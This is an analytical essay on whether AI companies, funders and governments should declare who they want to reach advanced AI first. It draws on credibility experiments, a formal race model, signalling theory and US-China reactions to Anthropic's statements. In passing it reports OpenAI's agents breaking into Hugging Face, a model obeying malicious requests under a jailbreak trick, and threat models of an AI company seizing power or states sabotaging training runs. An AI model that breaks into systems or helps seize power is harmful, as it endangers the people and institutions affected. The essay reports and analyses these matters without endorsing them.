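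Others had reached similar conclusions about the company's motives. Jasmine Sun wrote in the New York Times, as quoted in The Week's *Anthropic*, that Amodei seems convinced that humanity's survival depends on his company building superintelligence before "less responsible" competitors such as OpenAI and the Chinese government. A report by The Information, published in Chinese translation as 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), claimed that Amodei had long worried that Sam Altman and OpenAI would end up controlling the most powerful AI. Some staff joked that he had "Sama derangement syndrome". The report relies on investors, employees and former employees, so it is evidence of what people around Amodei believe about him. Fortune reported that Samuel Marks, an Anthropic researcher who stressed that he was speaking only for himself, said publicly in September that companies keep building partly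 because they fear "less responsible" competitors.

Anthropic openly declares a preference between countries. Its paper on AI leadership in 2028 says that responsibility for the most advanced AI should rest with democratically elected governments, not authoritarian regimes. After the White House meeting of 29 September, Amodei told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins" and that "we can win safely", where "we" meant the United States, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic CEO cites AI benefits and risks after White House meeting*. Anthropic has been much less explicit about whether it wants to beat OpenAI and, if so, what it would do after winning.

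*AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that six companies signed a voluntary safety accord at a White House meeting. Anthropic later said that "you can't do safety from second place", and the remark attracted a lot of attention. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin included it in a list of nine things that made him ask what Anthropic really was. Zvi reproduces the list along with Amodei's long reply. Read literally, the remark is a claim about where safety work is possible, and it gives every company, including OpenAI, the same reason to come first.

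Amodei answered in October that his strategy had always been the race to the top, and that it works far better for a company at the frontier. According to Zvi's summary, he conceded that Anthropic could have handled the remark, a letter to Congress and a draft bill better. The table shows what is on record about the most disputed items, how critics interpret each, and how Anthropic explains it.

| On record | What critics infer | Anthropic's explanation |
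|---|---|---|
| Deals for \$500 billion of computing power, and a team designing its own chips | It intends to win | Ordinary business, which began before it called for a slower pace |
| A new safety policy without the old promise to stop alone | It will race for as long as its rivals do | It needs flexibility |
| The remark about second place | Safety has become an argument for racing | Setting an example works best from the frontier |
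| A draft federal bill that makes it hard to block a model | It wants rules that won't restrain it | An early draft of its ideas, for discussion with a few congressional offices |
| A delay of at least six weeks in training its next model | A gesture, since outsiders can't check it | Time for better security and alignment |

The leaked draft bill particularly damaged Anthropic's credibility because the public could compare what the company said with what it had circulated quietly. Amodei had called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have needed to ask a federal court to block a model, supported by an independent evaluator's assessment. Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the company wanted courts to act fast but also to guard against abuse. Zvi thought this looked like putting business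 interests first, and pointed out that the draft's thresholds of \$1 billion in damage or 50 deaths would have missed the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Cimino replied to such complaints that the thresholds came from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider them.

None of these items proves that the plan CA23 describes exists. A company that wanted only to make money, or to stay near the front without finishing first, would also buy computing power. The pivotal act is the weakest part of the inference, because nothing in the table requires one. Amodei has also publicly opposed AI companies seizing power. When critics accused Anthropic of wanting to hand control of society to AI, he replied that he would say so openly if he thought it was a good idea, as he had with many other unpopular views. Zvi compared the denial with Amodei's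 earlier statements and found them consistent. The closest thing to a counterexample was a slide from a 2023 company presentation.

Amodei's main defence is that Anthropic has kept to its principles even when this hurt the company. It supported SB 53 when regulation was unpopular. Its safeguards against biological weapons block so many innocent questions that biologists joke about them and competitors use them to promote their own models. It had Mythos, a much stronger class of model, in February 2026 but didn't release it generally until June, and he thinks this probably gave up a significant part of a several-month lead. Zvi agrees that these choices hurt Anthropic, but he thinks other considerations forced several of them.

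These are costly signals, meaning actions people find credible because an insincere company wouldn't take them. They are decent evidence that Anthropic cares about safety, but much weaker evidence that it has no hidden preference about who should lead, because a company that cares a great deal about safety could think it ought to win for that very reason.

Outsiders also have to be able to see what the speaker gives up. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the delayed training or will see the new one. It accepts that the delay is real mainly because Anthropic had mentioned it in its October share-sale prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. The prospectus presented the delay as a risk to investors, while Amodei's essay a month later presented it as an example of leadership.

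Vagueness has hurt Anthropic too. Some early supporters believed it had promised not to push the frontier of AI capability, though one employee says he never had that impression before he joined. A LessWrong commenter argued that if Anthropic attracted money and recruits by giving that impression, it shouldn't be able to say later that it had promised nothing.

### When scientists take sides

Experiments on other kinds of expert give some idea of what declaring a favourite costs. None of those below tested AI researchers.

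In October 2020 the journal Nature endorsed Joe Biden for president. Floyd Jiuyun Zhang, in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (2023), tested the effect on 4,260 Americans the following summer. He showed a random half the endorsement and the rest an announcement about the journal's new design. Among Trump supporters, those who saw the endorsement trusted Nature much less and scientists in general a little less. When Zhang offered participants articles about COVID-19 from various sources, the endorsement cut Trump supporters' requests for Nature articles by more than a third. The endorsement hardly raised Biden supporters' trust in the journal, and Zhang found little evidence that it changed anyone's opinion of either candidate.

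So Nature lost credibility and gained almost nothing by endorsing a candidate, at least among people who heard about it this way. The journal responded in an editorial that it would still endorse candidates when necessary.

Most people don't feel as strongly about Anthropic and OpenAI as they do about Biden and Trump, so a researcher who named a favourite company would probably lose less of the general public's trust than Nature did by endorsing Biden. If she compared the companies' safety practices, she would also be speaking within her field, as Nature was not. In Washington, her loss of trust could be closer to Nature's. PJ Media's *Anthropic Wants a Reset. Trump Should Think Twice* (2026) describes Anthropic as a political actor full of former Biden officials, and a reader who agrees may treat praise for the company as praise for the Democrats.

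In that respect she is more like the scientist in *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (2017) by John Kotcher and colleagues. They showed 1,235 Americans a Facebook post by a fictional climate scientist, Dave Wilson, which came in six versions. In one he only reported a finding about carbon dioxide. In three others he described health risks, weighed up policies or called for action in general terms. In the last two he supported either limits on emissions from coal power stations or more nuclear plants. Only the nuclear version damaged his credibility, which was about equal in the other five. No version changed readers' trust in climate scientists as a group.

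The experiment had about 200 readers for each version and would often have missed a drop smaller than a quarter of a standard deviation, so its finding of "no difference" means only that there was no large difference. It also tested statements about policies, such as Wilson's call for limits on coal, which would not enrich a company owned by his friends. Someone who says "Anthropic should reach advanced AI first" is helping a particular business, so readers may look for a personal motive that they had no reason to suspect in Wilson.

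Eleonora Alabrese, Francesco Capozza and Prashant Garg studied a wider range of political opinion in *Politicized Scientists* (2024). They showed several thousand Americans profiles of invented academics whose social media posts ran from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. Participants rated neutral academics the most credible. The further an academic's posts were from neutral in either direction, the less people believed the academic or wanted to read their work, and people with opposing views reacted worst. The study's design differs too much from Zhang's to count as a replication, but the findings are consistent. If the pattern holds for AI, saying "I would slightly prefer Anthropic to OpenAI" should damage a speaker's credibility less than campaigning for Anthropic.

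### Admitting a conflict of interest

Many people with a favourite also have money in it. The usual advice is to disclose the money and let the audience judge, but Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore found a problem with this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). In their experiment, about 150 students played a guessing game. Estimators saw jars of coins briefly and from a distance, and guessed how much money was in them. Advisers could study the jars up close and send the estimators a suggested value. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate, while others earned more when the estimator guessed too high. When the adviser gained from high guesses, the experimenters told some estimators about the conflict of interest.

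Advisers with no conflict of interest suggested about \$16.50 on average, those with a secret conflict about \$20, and those with a disclosed conflict about \$24. Estimators discounted the advice more when they knew about the conflict, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so their estimates were less accurate than if the conflict had stayed secret.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore suggested two reasons. An adviser who expects people to discount what he says may exaggerate to compensate, and he may feel entitled to exaggerate because he has warned them. Their follow-up, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), found evidence for both. It also found that showing people biased and unbiased advice side by side was a partial remedy.

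Like the advisers, an Anthropic shareholder who writes "I own shares in Anthropic, so make up your own minds" might then feel free to praise the company more than he otherwise would. But the students were strangers who would never meet again, whereas AI safety is a small field where people remember who exaggerated. Also, only the advisers were in a position to know the correct answer about the jars. Other experts on AI companies can contradict the shareholder in public, which gives readers the side-by-side comparison that helped in the later study.

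Sunita Sah and Loewenstein found a more encouraging effect in *Nothing to Declare* (2014). Advisers who could choose whether to accept a conflict of interest were more likely to refuse it if they had to disclose it, and their advice improved. A researcher can likewise refuse shares in an AI company, though she can't avoid having an opinion about which company is safer.

### Weighing discovery against declaration

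The most relevant evidence on how being caught hiding a favourite affects a speaker's credibility comes from a trust game. In *Promises and Lies* (2006), Maurice Schweitzer, John Hershey and Eric Bradlow had people decide over several rounds whether to hand money to a partner. The money would grow, and the partner could then share it or keep it all. The experimenters controlled the partner's moves and had him keep the money at first. If he then behaved well for several rounds, people came to trust him again. If he had also deceived them about what he was going to do, their trust never fully recovered, even after a promise and an apology.

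The deceived players had heard something false, so the result applies better to a funder who denies having a favourite than to one who stays silent. But silence can also hurt a funder's reputation. Leslie John, Kate Barasz and Michael Norton found in *Hiding personal information reveals the worst* (2016) that people often thought worse of someone who declined to answer an embarrassing question than of someone who admitted to the embarrassing behaviour. A funder may avoid some of this by announcing in advance that it never answers such questions.

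Let *d* be the share of an audience's trust that a funder loses by declaring a preference, *c* the share he loses if people discover that he hid it, and *p* the chance that they discover it. If he hides it, he loses *p* × *c* on average, so hiding preserves more trust than declaring only if *p* is less than *d* ÷ *c*. If he would lose 15% of the audience's trust by declaring and 60% by being discovered, hiding is better only when the chance of discovery is below 25%.

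Those figures are invented, but they show how quickly hiding a favourite stops being worthwhile as more people learn of it. If three colleagues know and each has a 5% chance of revealing it, the chance that at least one does is about 14%. With ten colleagues it is about 40%, and the funder would have done better to declare his favourite. People may also infer it from his grants, even if no colleague reveals it.

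Speakers already suspected of having a favourite lose less credibility by declaring one. If most of Washington already thinks a funder works for Anthropic, he has little left to lose by saying which company he prefers, and explaining why may even win some listeners back. A researcher whom everyone considers neutral has more to lose by declaring a preference. She also has more to lose if she is caught hiding one, because people have relied on her neutrality. The formula includes only the speaker's own credibility, not the harm to people who made decisions based on a false impression.

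### Helen Toner's paper

Helen Toner was on OpenAI's board and worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology when the center published *Decoding Intentions*, her paper with Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels, in October 2023. The paper is about how governments and companies can use costly signals to show that they mean what they say about AI.

Toner and her co-authors compared OpenAI with Anthropic. They thought OpenAI's long document about the risks of its GPT-4 model could have signalled caution, but that the earlier launch of ChatGPT had drowned out the signal by pushing other companies to hurry. Anthropic had held back its chatbot Claude until another company released something similarly capable, which they saw as a willingness to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT appeared to have set off.

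The comparison is about how the two companies behaved on particular occasions, not about which should reach advanced AI first. Someone could agree with all of it and still want OpenAI to get there before Anthropic.

Altman treated Toner's paper as an attack. According to Cade Metz, Tripp Mickle and Mike Isaac of the New York Times, in *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding* (2023), he told colleagues by email that he had reprimanded her. He thought the paper was dangerous to OpenAI, particularly while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company, and wrote that "any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight". Toner defended it as an academic paper. Senior people at OpenAI discussed whether to remove her. In March 2024 Altman apologised, without naming anyone, for how he had handled a director he believed was harming OpenAI. Later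 that year Toner said he had lied to other directors to get her off the board.

Altman was right that her position changed what the words meant to readers. They would have taken the same paragraphs from an ordinary academic as one more opinion about ChatGPT. A director sees things that outsiders don't, so readers could suspect that she knew something worse, even though the paper used public facts. Officials have the same problem. If a minister says that one company tests its models more carefully than another, investors will wonder whether that company will get the next contract.

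Toner may still have fulfilled her duty, and she has a stronger defence than a director of an ordinary business would. OpenAI's directors served a nonprofit whose stated purpose was to benefit humanity, and a true comparison with a more cautious rival could further that purpose even if it embarrassed the company.

A month later, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he hadn't been consistently candid with it, but gave the public few details. According to The Information, the board then asked Amodei about merging OpenAI with Anthropic, and he declined. Anyone who had read about the paper could now suspect that Toner preferred Anthropic and had acted on that preference. The published comparison didn't settle the matter, because Toner had never said which company she wanted in the lead, or whether she had a view.

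## How rivals and governments react to a stated preference

If an American official says that the United States must reach advanced AI before China does, Chinese officials may decide that losing would be worse than they had thought and cut back on safety to avoid it. The statement would then have made the race more dangerous for everyone, including the United States. Whether this happens depends on what Chinese officials already believed and whether they have reason to take the statement seriously.

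### How hostility makes a race less safe

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build AI in which precautions slow a team down. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds AI first. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster that is equally bad for every team.

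A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity. Enmity measures how strongly a team prefers itself as the leader. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe victory would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *d*, which is then roughly its chance of success. If the follower accepts defeat, it can expect *s* × (1 − *e*), because the leader succeeds with probability *s* and the follower values that success at 1 − *e*. The follower gains nothing by overtaking as long as *s* − *d* is no greater than *s* × (1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ *d* ÷ *e*. The leader can therefore choose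 a safety level of up to *d* ÷ *e*, or 1 if that fraction is greater than 1, without giving the follower a reason to overtake. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

With a lead of 0.2, the arithmetic looks like this:

| Follower's enmity | Leader's safety | What the follower expects if it accepts defeat | What it expects if it overtakes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 | 0.3 | The follower has no reason to overtake |
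| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 | 0.3 | The follower overtakes |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 | 0.05 | The follower has no reason to overtake |

When enmity rises from 0.4 to 0.8, the leader has to halve its safety to stay ahead, and the chance of disaster goes from 50% to 75%. The leader's own plans are the same in every row, so it takes more risk only because the follower fears its victory more.

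A longer lead has the opposite effect. With a lead of 0.4 and an enmity of 0.8, the leader could return to a safety level of 0.5. So a campaign to get further ahead makes the leader safer only if it increases the lead by a larger percentage than the follower's enmity. If the lead grows from 0.2 to 0.3 while enmity doubles from 0.4 to 0.8, safety falls from 0.5 to 0.375.

Hostile talk might also persuade a government that had stayed out of the race to join it. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 0.6 and every team's enmity is 0.8, the average chance of disaster in the model is 75% with two teams and about 81% with three. The risk rises because a third team makes it more likely that another team is close behind the leader.

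The model does not let teams make deals or sabotage rivals. It also assumes every team has the same enmity, although the two-team calculation depends only on the follower's, provided the leader still wants to win. Nobody knows how many months a lead of 0.2 represents, so the model can show the direction of hostility's effect but not its size. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims, though they find that teams usually take more risks when they know more about one another's capabilities.

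### When a rival has reason to believe what it hears

In this model, a statement can do harm or good only by changing how bad the follower expects the leader's victory to be. Saying "I hope A gets there first" hardly changes B's expectations, because it doesn't tell B what A would do after winning. Saying "A should get there first so that B's government can never threaten anyone again" might make B fear A's victory more.

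Much of what people say about the race is cheap talk, meaning messages that require no sacrifice to send and bind nobody. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in a 1982 paper that cheap talk can still inform a listener, but only as far as the speaker and the listener want the same thing. A leader in AI wants its rival to relax whether it plans to share the benefits or to dominate the rival. It would say "you have nothing to fear" in either case, so the rival can't infer the leader's intentions from that statement.

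Costly signals are more convincing. The political scientist James Fearon distinguished two kinds in a 1997 paper. A government can spend something now that it won't get back, or it can tie its hands, so that breaking its word later would hurt it. An American president could tie his hands by signing a treaty that lets Chinese inspectors into American data centres.

Suppose the follower thinks the leader is equally likely to be a sharer or a dominator. Its enmity would be 0.2 toward a sharer's victory and 1 toward a dominator's, for an average of 0.6, so a leader that is ahead by 0.2 can sustain a safety level of about 0.33. A speech that both kinds of leader would give does not change these figures. Now suppose every sharer would admit inspectors but only a quarter of dominators would. If the leader admits them, the follower sees a 20% chance that the leader is a dominator, its average enmity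 falls to 0.36, and the leader can sustain a safety level of about 0.56.

In that example, every sharer would have admitted inspectors, so the follower concludes that a leader that offers nothing is a dominator, and its safety level falls to 0.2. If the follower hadn't expected an offer, silence wouldn't change its opinion. Keeping quiet about a preference therefore avoids provoking a rival, but it doesn't reassure anyone who is already afraid. OpenAI's founders feared a dictatorship under Demis Hassabis even though DeepMind had never announced a plan for one.

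Threats are easier to believe than promises, because a country or company that is ahead and wants its rival to relax has no reason to make false threats. But speakers usually have other audiences too. A candidate can win votes by sounding tough on China, and an AI company that asks for limits on chip exports is also asking the government to hold back its cheaper competitors. Officials in Beijing could reasonably dismiss some of these statements as politics or business.

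The speaker also needs some say over what the winner does. An engineer in California who wants an American victory gives Beijing little reason to think differently about one, whereas a president can impose or lift export controls. A chief executive is somewhere in between because he can't make American policy but decides what his company builds and can get a hearing in Washington. Toner's seat on OpenAI's board gave her comparison extra weight for a similar reason.

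### Two messages about the American lead

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, described American policy in two rather different ways. In September 2022 he said that the United States had once been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but that in advanced chips it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". Three weeks later the administration restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. In April 2023 Sullivan called these controls tailored measures and rejected Beijing's claim that they were a technology blockade.

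The administration took the softer line when it spoke to Chinese leaders directly. According to the White House, Biden told Xi Jinping in an April 2024 phone call that the United States would protect its security without unduly limiting trade. But the administration had tightened the chip controls six months earlier.

Both messages could be sincere, since a government can want the largest possible lead in a few technologies and ordinary trade in everything else. But a Chinese official who had to choose between them would probably give more weight to the message about the lead, because the controls cost American chipmakers a great deal of money and the reassurance cost nothing. A private assurance is weaker still in one respect, because nobody outside the conversation can hold the speaker to it, but a president can offer it without opponents at home calling him soft.

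### What race talk has done so far

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that talk of a race could be harmful even if nobody was seriously racing. They distinguished this danger from those of an actual race and of somebody winning it. They thought people who believed they were in a race would cut corners on safety and find it harder to cooperate.

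The Cold War offers a precedent for racing against a rival wrongly believed to be ahead. In the late 1950s John F. Kennedy and other American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. By 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a handful of long-range missiles and that the United States was ahead. The United States still deployed a thousand Minuteman missiles, though it had other reasons for building them.

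Talk of an AI race is now central to American politics. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a congressional commission that in 2024 recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. It also quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, who wrote in August 2026 of the need to "slow geopolitical rivals".

The best-documented effect of saying publicly who should reach advanced AI first is on domestic policy. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, traces how officials and companies use the fear of losing to argue against safety rules, an argument he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". In March 2025, for example, OpenAI, advising the American government on its AI plans, warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". That May, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year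 ban on state AI regulation, whose supporters said the United States would otherwise lose to China.

Abiri thinks the sacrifice wouldn't produce much of a lead, citing figures that show the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine per cent to two in thirteen months. His documents show that companies find the argument useful, but not how many officials it persuaded, since some would have opposed regulation without it. The argument sometimes fails, as when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban on state regulation.

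There is much less evidence that American talk has made *China* go faster. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race would create a security dilemma, in which each country's attempt to protect itself frightens the other, and they advise the United States not to provoke a race. But they also write that China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If so, years of American race talk haven't had the effect that Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh feared, at least in Beijing. China could still start racing, though, so provoking it remains a risk.

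Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, explain why a rival's expectations might matter so much. They first set out the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. If neither country races, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country should therefore race whatever it expects the other to do, so nothing either one says should change the other's choice.

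They reject this picture because racing also endangers the winner, who may lose control of the AI or start a war. They don't claim the numbers are precise, but changing one of them shows how this danger affects the choice. Suppose it reduces the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 2.5. A country that is sure its rival will hold back should now hold back too, because it gets 3 by holding back and 2.5 by racing. A country that is sure its rival will race should still race, because it gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing becomes the better choice once the chance that the rival will race exceeds 20%. A speech that raised a government's estimate of that chance from 15% to 25% would therefore lead it to race instead of holding back, even if it thought no worse of the speaker's country than before.

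Stating a preference for one's own country does less harm if the speaker also makes clear that he doesn't want it to race. Saying "I would rather America led, and I want both countries to slow down" gives Beijing less reason to speed up than stating the preference alone, as long as Beijing believes the speaker wants both countries to slow down.

### An invitation to sabotage

A frightened rival could also try to stop the leader. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states would respond to an aggressive bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. They expected rivals to begin by spying. Rivals might then corrupt a training run or launch cyberattacks on data centres, and could bomb them as a last resort. They called the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction,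 and thought an American Manhattan Project for AI would provoke such sabotage.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", the belief that whoever builds superintelligence first could easily disable every other country's defences and then stay in charge for good. A rival government that believes this can't safely wait to see how the winner behaves, and may decide that even going to war now is better than submitting later.

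Open declarations matter because a rival can photograph a data centre from space but can't see what it is for. The same chips could design medicines or help win permanent control of the world, and the rival has to guess which is intended unless the other country's president announces that he wants permanent control.

Silence would offer little protection, however, if the rival already assumes the worst. Sabotage might fail, because a saboteur has to find the right computers and strike before the leader has copied the system elsewhere. These difficulties and the risk of retaliation make an attack less likely, but a government that expected to lose everything might still try one.

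Leopold Aschenbrenner, as quoted by Amadori and colleagues, wants the United States to win decisively but would offer China a deal once an American victory was clear. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and both countries would agree on safety rules and on limiting the spread of the technology. He wants the deal partly to avoid a last-ditch Chinese attempt at sabotage.

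China would be most tempted to attack before the United States had won, but under Aschenbrenner's plan the United States would offer the deal only afterward, when nobody could make it keep its word. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a similar point about preventive war, which they think is particularly plausible if a country can't credibly commit in advance not to use AGI for domination.

Stated limits would reassure a rival more if they took effect during the race. The United States could share a medical model now, or accept inspections while China still had the means to object to what the inspectors found. The promise would be believable because the United States would give up some of its lead to keep it.

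Rivals' reactions also depend on what a speaker says the victory would be for. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei hoped that democracies could turn superiority in AI into a durable advantage, and that this might lead to an "eternal 1991", by which he meant a world where democracies keep the upper hand. But the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, and China's Communist Party could easily read the phrase as a plan for its own removal.

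### Anthropic's case for a democratic lead

On 14 May 2026 Anthropic stated its preference at length in *2028* (2026): "Democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI development and deployment." The paper describes two futures. In the better one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones by 2028, because the United States has stopped chip smuggling and prevented Chinese companies from copying American models by harvesting their answers. In the worse one, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and the Communist Party uses them to repress people at home and break into computer systems abroad.

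Anthropic argues that dictators have always needed people to watch and arrest others, and that powerful AI could remove this limit on their power. It also argues, in line with the race model, that if Chinese companies are close behind, American companies will feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments will hesitate to pass rules. It says a longer lead would relieve that pressure. Anthropic adds that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. It cites an American government test in which a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick, compared with 8% for American models.

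The model also shows that Anthropic's plan depends on Beijing's reaction, which this argument leaves out, as well as on chips. Anthropic estimated that American models were at least several months ahead when it wrote. If "several" means six, a lead of 12 to 24 months would be two to four times as long. Doubling China's enmity would then cancel the whole gain in safety from a 12-month lead, and quadrupling it would cancel the gain from a 24-month lead. These figures are only a rough guide because they treat months as units of capability.

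If Chinese leaders already see an American victory as close to the worst possible outcome, the plan can hardly make them fear it much more, and the longer lead is nearly all gain. The plan looks riskier if they are still undecided. Anthropic describes the Communist Party as highly motivated to make China the leading AI power, while Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. Both could be right, since a government can want to sell the most AI without trying to build a system that dominates the world.

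Anthropic tried to soften the message by saying that it deeply respects the Chinese people and hopes for peace, that its concern is with powerful authoritarian governments, and that it supports safety talks with Chinese experts. It also warned against the word "race", because there may be no finish line at which one side wins for good. But most of this reassurance is for the Chinese public and Chinese scientists, while the paper calls the government that decides how fast China develops AI a threat. The paper doesn't say what democracies would promise not to do with their lead. In the paper's better scenario, Chinese AI companies sell to hardly anyone outside a narrow group of autocracies. Like Aschenbrenner, Anthropic expects talks to go best once the United States is far ahead.

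Critics also doubted the evidence. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, from ChinAI, a newsletter about Chinese AI, compared Anthropic's policy papers to religious dogma and accused the company of being unwilling to consider contrary evidence.

### Beijing and Trump answer Amodei

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) combined the same preference with a call to slow down. He wrote on 12 September that refusing to build AI could leave it in the hands of authoritarian powers, and warned that a Chinese lead would be a "grave danger for the United States and the world". *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on China's remote use of data centres abroad. Yet he thought a worldwide slowdown would need China's cooperation.

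Chinese officials and state media responded within two days. The Global Times, a state-run newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions for containing China. Asked about it at a press conference, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the governance of AI. The commerce ministry also responded.

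It is hard to know how much of this was a reaction to Amodei's preference. According to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), three American security agencies had accused Chinese developers days earlier of maliciously copying American models. China's commerce ministry had called the accusation groundless and said that the United States wanted a monopoly on AI. Trump and Xi were also due to meet on 24 September, which gave both governments a reason to set out their positions. And the chip controls had been in force for almost four years, so Beijing already knew before Amodei's essay that many Americans wanted to stay ahead.

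The replies were also just talk, and a spokesman's irritation doesn't show that China trained a model any faster. On 13 September the head of China's Ministry of State Security published an essay that accused "certain nations" of using their advantages in AI to hold others back. But he had also called for China to speed up work on a system for managing AI risks, which one wouldn't expect from a government that had decided to abandon caution. Later that month, Axios reported, Washington and Beijing agreed to open a channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on the technology. So the essay didn't prevent talks, though nobody can tell whether a gentler essay would have led to better ones.

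Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked, if the United States wants China's help with safety while denying it the best chips, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" To answer her, Amodei would need to say what China would get in return for slowing down, or what it would have to do for the chip controls to end. Polite wording wouldn't be enough, because China would object to the controls however he described them.

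Amodei's wording could still have made his own readers less willing to cooperate with China. Falcucci, in *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter to Singapore's Straits Times, accepts that Amodei's arguments for export controls may be sound. But he points to research in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate with it against a common threat. He would put less emphasis on the threat from China and more on what both countries stand to lose, as American and Soviet negotiators did in nuclear arms control talks. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States can't just stop while China continues, but asks how China would react to the overwhelming advantage Amodei wanted.

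Amodei met just as much opposition in Washington. The day after the essay appeared, Trump played down calls for government action, saying the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". The following Monday he called efforts to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, as The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026) reports.

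Trump and Amodei agreed that a Chinese lead would be terrible. Amodei concluded that the United States should protect its lead with chip controls and then use it to slow down, while Trump concluded that it shouldn't slow down at all. Trump didn't get this view from Amodei's essay, since he had campaigned for American dominance in AI long before it was published. But their disagreement shows a risk of stating a preference as part of a larger argument. People who like the preference can adopt it and ignore the restraint that was supposed to come with it.

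### Reprisals nearer home

In September 2025 Anthropic acted on its preference by ceasing to serve companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by businesses in China or other restricted regions. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic that December, said that no other frontier company had gone so far. Amodei later put the lost revenue at several hundred million dollars. Giving up that much revenue is good evidence that Anthropic means what it says about China. But the same evidence that impresses senators also convinces Beijing that the hostility is real.

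Yao Shunyu, an Anthropic researcher and a physicist by training, left for Google DeepMind that same month after less than a year at Anthropic. He wrote afterwards that Anthropic's anti-Chinese statements, including one that called China an adversarial nation, accounted for about 40% of his decision. He thought most people at Anthropic would disagree with such statements, but he didn't feel he could stay. He said he mostly couldn't discuss his other reasons because they involved internal information.

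Anthropic's preference between countries helped one of its main corporate rivals recruit a researcher. A single departure, with most of the reasons undisclosed, doesn't show how many others felt the same way or turned down a job because of it. But a large share of the world's AI researchers come from China, so a company that calls their country an enemy takes a risk that it wouldn't take by criticising OpenAI. Anthropic was more careful in its May 2026 paper, which criticised the Communist Party rather than the country.

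The American government's quarrel with Anthropic in 2026 was much more serious, but its main cause was a dispute over how the Pentagon could use Anthropic's models, rather than a preference about who should lead. In January Amodei had published another long essay, which demanded that democracies use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. The Pentagon already used Anthropic's models and wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

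On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and called the firm a "radical left, woke company". Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, declared it a risk to the military's supply chain, a label the government normally reserves for companies that a foreign enemy might exploit. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California suspended the measures and found that the government had probably punished the company for publicly criticising the government. An appeals court in Washington declined in April to suspend a similar order under a different law.

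Anthropic was punished even though it and Trump both wanted the United States to lead, because the government objected to the conditions Anthropic had attached to its support. This makes it harder to follow the advice to reassure rivals by stating limits. A promise that American AI will never carry out mass surveillance or fire weapons on its own might calm people abroad, but American officials may see it as a company telling them how to defend the country.

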